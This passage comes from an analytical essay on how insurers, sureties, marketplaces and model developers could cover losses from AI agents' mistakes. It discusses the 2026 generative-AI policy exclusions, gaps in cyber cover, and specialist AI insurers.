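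A legal requirement to name a responsible person would help an underwriter find the operator, but wouldn't give the operator any money. The personal promises that sureties get from builders' owners would be more useful. An operator's owner with a house and savings could make the same promise instead of putting down a deposit. But checking the owner's finances and enforcing the promise would cost too much for a single $500 report.

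### What insurers sold and excluded in 2026

Unlike a bonded builder, an insured operator doesn't normally have to repay the insurer for a covered loss, so it has less reason to be careful. Insurers usually try to restore some of that incentive by making the policyholder pay the first part of each loss or by charging more after a claim.

Rosanes (2026) reported in September, in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, that most insurers' policies didn't mention AI. An operator might be covered, but might have to argue about it after a loss. Trout and colleagues also found that most of the insurance risk from agents sat in existing policies whose premiums didn't account for it.

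Some insurers have begun to remove that cover. In January 2026, the company that drafts standard wording for American general liability policies introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. General liability insurance mainly pays when a business injures somebody or damages their property. According to Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, there are three standard exclusions:

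| What the exclusion applies to | What the insurer stops covering when generative AI is the cause |
|---|---|
| The whole general liability section | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| Personal and advertising injury only | Personal and advertising injury |
| Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

A lawyer told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions, and expected the insurers to adopt the wording soon. The exclusions could apply to many systems. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) notes that they define generative AI as any system trained on data that can create content or responses, including code, and expects disputes over what coverage they remove. Lyons illustrates the insurers' concern with a faulty AI inspection system, which could pass a whole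 production run with the same defect and lead to thousands of identical claims.

These exclusions probably wouldn't change much for the billing company, because general liability insurance was already unlikely to pay for wrong invoices, which injure nobody and don't clearly damage property. The operator would more likely claim on errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes that cost a client money. But Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reported in November that AI exclusions were becoming more common in those policies too.

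Cyber insurance might not cover the invoices either. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that most cyber policies require a security event, such as a break-in. An agent's mistake may not involve such an event if it applies the wrong discounts using access the company gave it. In August, cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing wording applied to AI. Some in the industry were discussing exclusions for a single model's failure across many companies, and for costly decisions by an agent that was working as designed.

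Claims Journal lists Armilla AI, Munich Re's aiSure and AXA XL among the companies that insure against bad AI work, such as a model performing worse than expected or inventing information. Harbor raised $10 million to monitor all of a customer's agents, block their bad decisions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor's approach is the closest to a surety's, because the company with money at stake also monitors the work. It would suit a business that runs many agents better than a client that hires an unknown operator once.

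Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer cover worth billions by 2030 if they share data on failures and agree on standards. Underwriters may also need to examine the businesses they insure more closely. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one business in five said it had mature controls for autonomous agents.

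### Marketplaces and developers as guarantors

A marketplace is probably better placed than a separate surety to guarantee small jobs. It can check an operator's legal identity once, keep a record of every job and close the account after a fraud. If a proper check costs $500 and the operator does 100 reports a year at $500 each, the check adds $5 to each report. If the operator did only one report, the check would cost as much as the fee. The marketplace can also recover a claim from the operator's later earnings without going to court.

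That works only while the operator has earnings to lose. A marketplace could hold back some of each payment to new operators, though this would bring back the disputes that retention causes in construction. A marketplace that both paid for failures and decided whether they had happened would also have a reason to reject valid claims. An outside arbitrator could decide the larger claims.

The model's developer is the other obvious candidate to guarantee the work. It usually has more money than the operator, can't easily change its name, and can correct a fault in the model for every client at once. Some developers already protect customers against certain legal claims. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* cites Microsoft's 2023 commitment, which covers copyright claims over its AI products' output. A promise to pay for a wrong discount would be much harder to price, because the error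 might come from the model, the operator's instructions or the client's old records. The developer would also face all the claims from a shared fault, so it would probably want a low cap on its total liability.
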